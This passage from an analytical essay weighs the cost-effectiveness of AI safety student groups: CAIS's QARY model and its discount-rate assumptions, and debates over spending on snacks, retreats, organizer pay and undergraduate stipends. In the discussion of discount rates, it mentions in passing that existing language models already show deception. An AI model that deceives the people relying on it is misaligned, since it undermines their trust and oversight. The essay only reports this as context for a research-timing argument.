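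Other work counts for more or less than that. CAIS counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. For each participant, the total over 60 years is

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) d*t*

The program's benefit is this total with the program minus the total without it, summed over participants.

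In CAIS's simple first example, a $200,000 program takes ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years and work until year 60. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work on adversarial robustness with the program, and on something irrelevant to safety without it. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average, and the ten together add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1M.

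CAIS then modeled a student group with a budget of $350,000 at a top university, similar to the AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and added its assumptions in stages:

| Assumptions added at each stage | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 180 | 520 |
| Chance of a research career, and the weight of each type of job | 170 | 470 |
| Ability, and relevance of the research topic | 980 | 2,800 |
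| Productivity, leaving AI, and the time discount | 50 | 140 |

The group starts far ahead of the simple example because it reaches many more students for its money. At the earlier rate, 180 QARYs implies roughly 150 students. CAIS counted only students new to the group that year, about a third of those it would expect to participate meaningfully. Replacing the flat 2% with estimates of who gets into a PhD program or a research job barely changes the total, but the third stage multiplies it almost sixfold. CAIS put the average ability of the group's undergraduates at about 1 and its PhD students at about 1.5, so most of the increase must come from relevance, the judgment that the group moves people onto much more useful topics. The last stage then removes 95% of the benefit, mainly because most of the research is years away.

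The final result is 50 QARYs for $350,000, or about $7,000 each. CAIS compared the group with three other student programs and with paying researchers directly. One program, the Atlas Fellowship, was a ten-day course with scholarships for high school students.

| Program | Budget | QARYs per $1M | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 | About $2,900 |
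| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 | About $6,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 140 | About $7,000 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 | About $29,000 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 | About $52,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 4.7 | About $209,000 |

One researcher can produce many QARYs in a year, so $7,000 per QARY is not as cheap as it looks next to a researcher's salary. CAIS assumed that the funded scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives almost 100 QARYs in a year. With a scientist of average ability, the same $500,000 would buy QARYs at a rate of about 17 per $1M, and the student group would look eight times as cost-effective as the scientist instead of slightly less. So the model is not a reliable guide to whether a funder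 should support a group or hire a scientist.

The group's 50 QARYs can also be converted into careers. A scientist of average ability who starts in five years, on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, produces about 15 QARYs at a 20% discount rate, ignoring slow early years and the chance of leaving. The group therefore adds three or four such careers, at roughly $100,000 each. That cost is a little more than the pessimistic figure for the invented group above and well under Kwa's limit.

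### How far to trust it

When CAIS varied its assumptions, relevance affected the results most. Two reasonable views about which topics are useful could change the estimated impact a thousandfold. The results were fairly stable when CAIS varied labor costs, fixed costs and job prospects, but some of those tests covered a narrow range. CAIS raised and lowered the chance of getting a research job by only about a third, and the true chance could easily be further off. Varying the weight given to different kinds of research job had a bigger effect on the student group, by a factor of three or more, probably because the group includes PhD students.

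The inputs are also weak. The student group is a composite of real groups rather than a single group whose members were tracked. CAIS surveyed people who run such programs, but wrote that most assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought" before staff adjusted them. Two readers asked about the inputs and received no answer. One asked which inputs came from evidence and which from CAIS's own opinions. The other found every ability parameter in the published code set to 1 and asked where the funded scientist's tenfold ability came from.

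The model counts only technical research, so it assigns no value to a member who goes into policy or founds an organization. This omission has become more serious. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists who can run programs and start projects, and the model would give a group no credit for producing them.

The $350,000 budget is also about 25 times Kairos's average grant of about $14,000. CAIS's estimate of 140 QARYs per $1M can't simply be scaled down to predict two QARYs from a $14,000 grant, because a small group differs from Harvard's in more than its budget. CAIS's ranking of undergraduate research stipends above student groups is probably more useful, but the stipends went to students who already had some connection to safety research, perhaps through a group.

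### The price of waiting

The research discount rate accounts for most of the fall from 2,800 to 140. CAIS valued research a year from now at 20% less than research today, so work eight years away, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD, counts for 17% as much. In the simple example, this discount alone cuts 58 QARYs per $1M to about 3.

CAIS's reason was that new research topics often grow exponentially. If a topic had started a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers today, and CAIS thought even 30% plausible. Early researchers also have more influence over a small field's direction. The opposite view is that the best safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study, so later work could be worth more than work now. CAIS replied that existing language models already showed some of the relevant problems, such as deception.

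This disagreement affects how the programs rank. The student group ranks first among the four student programs at very high discount rates, because it includes PhD students who can contribute soon, but it ties for last at very low rates. In 2022, CEA staff similarly worried that outreach to students might not be worthwhile for someone who expected the decisive period for AI within five to ten years.

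Later estimates are shorter. When Kairos began in 2024, it expected its best participants to take one to three years to start having an impact. In 2026 it estimated five to nine months, though only for the most promising people, perhaps the top 30% in its program for group organizers and the top 10% in SPAR, its research program. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* similarly reports that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved.

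At a 20% discount rate, a career that starts in seven months is worth about 37% more than the same career starting in two years, and about five times as much as one starting in eight years. CAIS's 2023 estimate may therefore be too low for a group's strongest members, if they now skip the PhD. Applying the same increase to everyone who finishes an introductory course would be a mistake.

Kairos attributes the faster starts mainly to a greater sense of urgency. Some people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, which does them real harm if it goes badly. If alarm about AI makes people start sooner, many would have done so without a student group. A fall in the counterfactual share from 50% to 36% would cancel the gain from starting in seven months instead of two years.

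## Deciding what to pay for: stipends, events and the criticism of group spending

Estimates of cost per career change use a group's total budget, but funders decide separately whether to pay for food, books, retreats and organizers' time. Each purchase can also change what other students think of the group. If a stipend brings in one recruit but seeing paid organizers drives another away, the funder has made no net gain. Much of the argument about this spending dates from 2022, when money for longtermist work seemed almost unlimited.

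### The free spending of 2022

George Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known complaints. EA groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and free retreats, and Rosenfeld now had to defend the spending more often than EA's ideas. The critics included committed members and a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. Rosenfeld also worried that the money would distort students' judgment, since a first-year who can get pay, flights and dinners by running a longtermist group has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who weren't convinced by longtermism but went along with it for the money.

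Rosenfeld still thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, and some readers thought frugality sent a worse signal than spending. When one of them first encountered EA, they doubted that people so hesitant to pay for retreats and student groups took their ideals seriously. Another, who hired staff, heard candidates ask why the salary was so low for such important work more often than why it was so high. But these reactions come from people who joined or applied, so we can't tell from them how many students walked away.

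Harvard's EA group collected some of the few numbers on discomfort with group spending when it asked guests at a spring retreat how uncomfortable the spending made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 who replied averaged 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. One person answered 9 but may have read the scale backwards, since they also praised the planning and suggested an addition that would have cost more. However, as the group acknowledged, everyone who answered had accepted a free retreat, and a student who found the idea distasteful would probably have stayed home. Asking people who declined the invitation or dropped out of the introductory course would be more useful.

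William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA, argued in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022) that failing to use the new money was as real a mistake as misusing it, and perhaps a more likely one. But he agreed that appearances mattered. Living on rice and beans is good evidence of sincerity because insincere people find it hard to keep up, whereas an outsider can't tell whether someone flies business class to save energy for important work or just for comfort. He advised people to avoid luxury on campuses, stop joking about money and close weak projects. This advice would prevent the worst excesses, but it doesn't help much with choosing between a retreat and a stipend.

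Another critic thought the biggest danger was attracting people who wanted only the money. The critic expected them to seek influence and hide information that might expose them, and honest people would then leave. This would be worse than simply losing half the budget, since the other half would still do good. The evidence was thin, consisting of secondhand remarks about how easy it was to get free things and one grantee whose project fit poorly with the donors' stated aims. Readers replied that anyone who wants repeated funding eventually has to show results. This is less reassuring for student groups, whose results take years to appear and are hard to attribute. The risk grows with the cash a person can take home, so it counts mainly against stipends and salaries rather than free food.

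Jack Lewars asked CEA and FTX to publish their calculations partly because students had complained. One student told him that CEA had sent their group $5,000 after hearing that it needed no money, and had told it to spend the money on dinners. Lewars presented this as anonymous hearsay. He also believed CEA's spending on groups might rise to about $50M a year. CEA replied that its 2022 groups budget was $5.4M and that it had no plans to spend $50M in the near future. It expected to spend about $1.5M on university groups at roughly 75 campuses, or about $20,000 per campus.

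That answered the fear about scale but not the request for calculations. Instead, Jessica McCurdy of CEA offered a comparison with companies such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, which spend about $1M a year recruiting at each of their target universities. A reader asked why CEA didn't compare its grants with other things EA donors could fund, such as the charities GiveWell recommends. The reader was right to ask, because McKinsey's budget is some evidence that spending money on students attracts them, but it isn't evidence that a group's next $5,000 would do more good than $5,000 of malaria nets.

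### CEA's withdrawal and the collapse of FTX

CEA gave up its program for leading universities several months before FTX failed, and money was not the reason. It thought other organizations served these groups better, partly because of a January 2022 survey in which full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's services 4.2 out of 7 on average and other organizations' services 5.1. Organizers had asked for management and job security, but weekly calls with a remote manager helped less than CEA had hoped. CEA also feared that its presence discouraged others from trying something better. It said its view of who should do the work had changed, but that it was as keen as ever on groups at these universities.

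FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The case for generous spending had rested partly on his fortune. MacAskill had calculated that about $200M spent on building EA had generated more than $30 billion in potential donations, a return of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth made up $24 billion of that total, and without it the return falls to around 30 to 1. That is still high, but it depends on a few very rich donors and is a poor guide to what a student group achieves.

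The collapse also weakened the idea that modest living shows good character. MacAskill had praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, but Bankman-Fried was dishonest with customers' money. A funder would gain more trust from students by publishing what it spends and why than by looking frugal.

### Food, books and rooms

The Centre for Effective Altruism now sets detailed limits on what EA groups can buy. Under its *Group Support Grants*, a group can spend up to $6 a person on snacks at an event and $20 on a meal, but normally only one or two meals a semester. It can also claim about $200 per event for a room, about $300 for posters and banners, and the cost of books. These amounts are based on San Francisco prices, and groups elsewhere adjust them to local costs.

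Snacks for 20 people at 12 weekly meetings cost at most $1,440, or $6 per person per meeting. Restaurant dinners at $20 each would cost $4,800, so they would have to produce more than three times as much to be equally good value. They probably don't, because $6 of snacks already gives a hungry student a reason to come, and the extra $14 mostly makes her evening nicer. CEA argued in *Apply now group support grants are back* (2025) that snacks can raise attendance, a room can determine whether an event happens at all, and books help motivated members learn more. Higher attendance doesn't necessarily mean more career changes, but snacks are cheap enough that they don't have to cause many to be worth buying. A group could also test the effect of food by serving it every other week.

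Small groups now get less by default. In 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Funding* offered smaller groups $2,500 to $4,500 a year and larger ones $8,000 to $9,000. Today a small group gets $400 to $1,500, a medium one $1,500 to $4,500 and a large one $4,500 to $9,000. Some groups that once counted as small may now count as medium, so the cut may be smaller than it looks.

CEA has also become stricter about how groups apply. It once gave groups a lump sum without asking for a budget. Now an organizer has to pass an interview (about three-quarters of active lead organizers do), fill in a budget template, sign an agreement, report halfway through and at the end, and keep receipts for purchases over $500. The process can take seven weeks. These checks make sense for a $9,000 grant, but for a $400 grant the staff and student time they take could easily be worth more than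 any waste they prevent. CEA thinks too few groups have applied. A simpler application for very small sums would probably be worth the occasional bad purchase.

Paying for food and rooms doesn't seem to reduce trust much. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that even these expenses are unusual at some universities, but it kept paying for them because it thought the benefits outweighed the costs.

### Retreats

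The best figures on cheap retreats come from *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024). As a CEA intern, Farestvedt examined the budgets and feedback from 15 retreats and interviewed 15 organizers and guests. The median university retreat had 15 guests and received $2,061 from CEA, or about $137 a person. In CEA's 2022 comparison of retreats with conferences, its retreats cost $1,573 a person, more than ten times as much.

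Guests most often said they had formed closer friendships with other members. Farestvedt argued that friends make people feel at home in a group and keep them involved for longer, so that they eventually do more useful work. This is plausible, but only the first step has much evidence. The strongest example was a national retreat in Hungary, which probably helped one guest meet a future employer in AI safety. If this was the only career change from the 12 retreats Farestvedt studied most closely, and each cost the $6,202 median for national retreats, the total cost was about $74,000. Giving the retreat a quarter of the credit for the job makes that about $300,000 per career change. The true figure could be much lower, because most university retreats cost far less than $6,202, but one example is very little evidence.

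The effect of a group's next dollar matters more than the average effect of its spending. Venues accounted for 60% of retreat spending, but Farestvedt concluded that the atmosphere mattered more than the venue's cost. People who had already been on a retreat also gained less from another. A group with $500 to spare would therefore do better to bring three or four newcomers before upgrading the cabin. Retreats also take organizers' time, and most organizers said their studies suffered. CEA pays up to $150 a person for two nights, allows one retreat per semester, and sets a higher bar for retreats than for ordinary expenses.

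The most serious criticism of retreats is about how they persuade students rather than their price. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) described attending a conference and a retreat near San Francisco three months after joining Columbia University's EA group. At the retreat, almost everyone said AI safety was the most important problem, and he had no time to check their arguments. He went home a convinced longtermist and became the group's president, but later decided he had been "duped". He resigned in 2023 and left the movement.

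Most of the surveys Farestvedt used were taken on the last day of a retreat, when Banerjee would have counted as a success. A funder should survey guests again a year later. McCurdy, who led CEA's university team, replied to Banerjee that retreats give students rare time to think about their lives and let them meet people who have acted on these ideas. She had found her own first retreats intense and hadn't felt she belonged, but she still considered them hugely valuable. Each account may be typical of some guests, which is another reason not to judge a retreat by its average score on the last day.

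### What organizers have earned

Pay for part-time organizers has varied a lot. In *Funds are available to fund non-EA-branded groups* (2021), Shlegeris invited people to ask the EA Infrastructure Fund for $20 to $50 an hour, including the employer's payroll tax. Open Philanthropy's later rates covered a narrower range.

| Who | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers of groups without the EA name, 2021 | $20–50 an hour, including payroll tax | Shlegeris |
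| Century Fellows, from 2022 | Over $100,000 a year in funding for two years | Bergal and Zabel |
| US undergraduates, by late 2024 | $21–27 an hour | Open Philanthropy |
| Other part-time organizers in the US, by late 2024 | $25–32 an hour | Open Philanthropy |
| Full-time organizers in the US, by late 2024 | $5,500–7,000 a month, plus up to 25% for technical expertise | Open Philanthropy |

The Century Fellowship was for unusually promising people early in their careers, including some full-time organizers. The other Open Philanthropy rates applied to its University Organizer Fellowship. Members of that fellowship could spend up to 10% of their grant time learning about their group's subject.

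In 2022, Bergal and Zabel were confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. For a group with 600 paid hours a year, the raise costs $9,000, or $180,000 for each group that becomes very strong instead of median. They thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. If a very strong group causes three career changes a year and a median group causes one, each extra change costs $90,000. If the raise improves the odds by only one point, each extra change costs $450,000. They weren't sure they would achieve five points and called the program an experiment.

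They also expected higher pay to attract some people who didn't share their goals. They were "funding work, not feelings", but an organizer's work is hard to measure, and such a person may leave for a better offer or quietly use the group for other purposes. However, they had also heard of promising people who chose less valuable paths because the pay was low.

Banerjee, who was paid as part of this experiment, called his pay "outrageous" and said it hadn't made him take the job more seriously. He thought most organizers came from wealthy families, so the money solved few real problems, and he was sure that Columbia's student newspaper would attack the group if it found out. He suggested paying only organizers who needed the money. Otherwise, he thought Open Philanthropy should cut the rate to about $15 an hour if its survey showed that pay helped somewhat, and stop paying organizers if it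 showed that pay made little difference.

### Why undergraduate stipends ended

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) writes that organizers reported being more motivated and effective, and working more hours, because of their stipends. Some couldn't have organized without the money. Open Philanthropy found that the average effect was "not enormous" but substantial. The true effect may be smaller, since the recipients were describing the benefits of their own pay.

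The same surveys found that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of stipends, or that organizers avoided mentioning them. Student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates. Rose argued that organizers already have to explain unusual ideas and shouldn't have to defend their pay as well. Still, he called the December 2024 decision difficult and said other funders might see it differently. In January 2025 he clarified that graduate students running groups outside EA could still get stipends, partly because paying them is less unusual.

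The commenter Habryka objected that choosing a less effective grant to look frugal wastes money, and that it puts organizers in an awkward position. A club that teaches people to judge spending by its results would have to explain that pay gets good results but looks bad to people who don't yet understand the idea. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular, because Open Philanthropy evidently believed ending stipends was better once it counted the effect on reputation. Habryka didn't deny that reputation mattered, but thought people respect consistent principles more than carefully managed appearances.

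Stein-Perlman is right that the calculation should include reputation. An organizer's main job is to persuade other students to act for altruistic reasons, and David T, another commenter, argued that paying organizers can undercut that message. He also pointed out that paid organizers may work more without being better value, since their extra hours cost money.

The calculation can still favor stipends. Suppose organizers work 600 hours at $24 an hour, for $14,400, and their group causes two career changes a year that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Without pay, they work 450 hours and the number of career changes falls proportionally, to 1.5. The stipends then add half a career change a year, at a cost of $28,800 per change. Even if a career change is worth only $126,000, the lowest value commenters proposed in the debate over Lewars's request, stipends are worthwhile unless they drive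 away about a fifth of the people who would have changed careers. But if unpaid organizers would cut their hours by only 10%, stipends stop being worthwhile when they drive away just over 4%. Open Philanthropy hasn't published how much organizers would cut their hours without pay or how many people stipends drive away, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the right choice.

Open Philanthropy's reasoning for ending undergraduate stipends is weaker for AI safety groups. In 2022, Bergal and Zabel expected good pay to seem more natural at these groups, because AI is a highly paid field and an AI safety group doesn't claim to be the best possible use of money. Two years later, Open Philanthropy ended the stipends for every kind of group, and Rose's announcement didn't include separate survey results for AI safety groups.

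### Students who can't afford to volunteer

Ending stipends may also shut out poorer students. Running a group is useful experience for someone who wants a job in EA or AI safety, and students who have to earn their rent can't easily do it unpaid. A commenter named Jason proposed keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at ordinary campus wages. To judge need, a funder could check whether an applicant receives financial aid or is giving up a paid campus job.

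McCurdy sympathized with this idea but said need was hard to track. CEA instead required organizers to request stipends, and held back part of the money until the end of the semester, when it could check that they had done the work. McCurdy had relied on part-time jobs at university, and being paid to run her group had freed her to work on what she thought mattered most. She turned the money down in her last semester because she didn't need it.

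One commenter guessed that few organizers had applied because of hardship. If so, helping those few would be cheap. Suppose three organizers share the 600 hours and one needs the money. Paying her $15 an hour for 200 hours costs $3,000, about a fifth of the full stipend bill, and may keep her from having to quit. Paying only her is also much easier to defend to other students. Some people will exaggerate their need and others will be too embarrassed to mention it, but a need-based stipend still seems better than paying every undergraduate or none.

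Neither of the main funders now offers this. CEA's group grants can't pay for anyone's time, although *Important announcement for groups pause of grant payouts* (2025) still listed stipends, "if applicable", from CEA's separate mentoring program. As of July 2026, Kairos still limited stipends to graduate students (Ogar, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, 2026). A doctoral student can therefore seek pay for running an AI safety group, but can't be paid from CEA's group grants for running an EA group at the same university.

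### Full-time organizers

A full-time organizer can stay after a class of students graduates and has time to meet far more people one to one. Paying a graduate to do a full-time job also looks less strange than paying a sophomore to run a club, and Open Philanthropy kept funding full-time organizers when it ended undergraduate stipends. But the worry that pay will bias an organizer's judgment is greater for full-time posts, because an organizer who comes to doubt the group's ideas risks her whole income by saying so.

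At $126,000 per career, a full-time organizer who costs $100,000 a year has to cause about 0.8 more career changes a year than students would have achieved without her. For a group that already causes two a year, that is a 40% improvement. This seems possible at a large university where students are turning away interested people for lack of time. It is a lot to expect of a group with a dozen members, for which $100,000 would pay for CEA's largest default grant for 11 years.

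In 2022, CEA could pay full-time organizers but struggled to manage them from a distance, which suggests that management is harder to provide than salaries. At the end of 2024, it still had no regular way for new full-time organizers to apply. Kairos's plan for regional organizers reduces the number of extra career changes each campus needs to justify the cost. If one organizer costs $100,000 and serves four groups, each group needs only 0.2 a year, provided that a quarter of an organizer's time is enough to make a difference.
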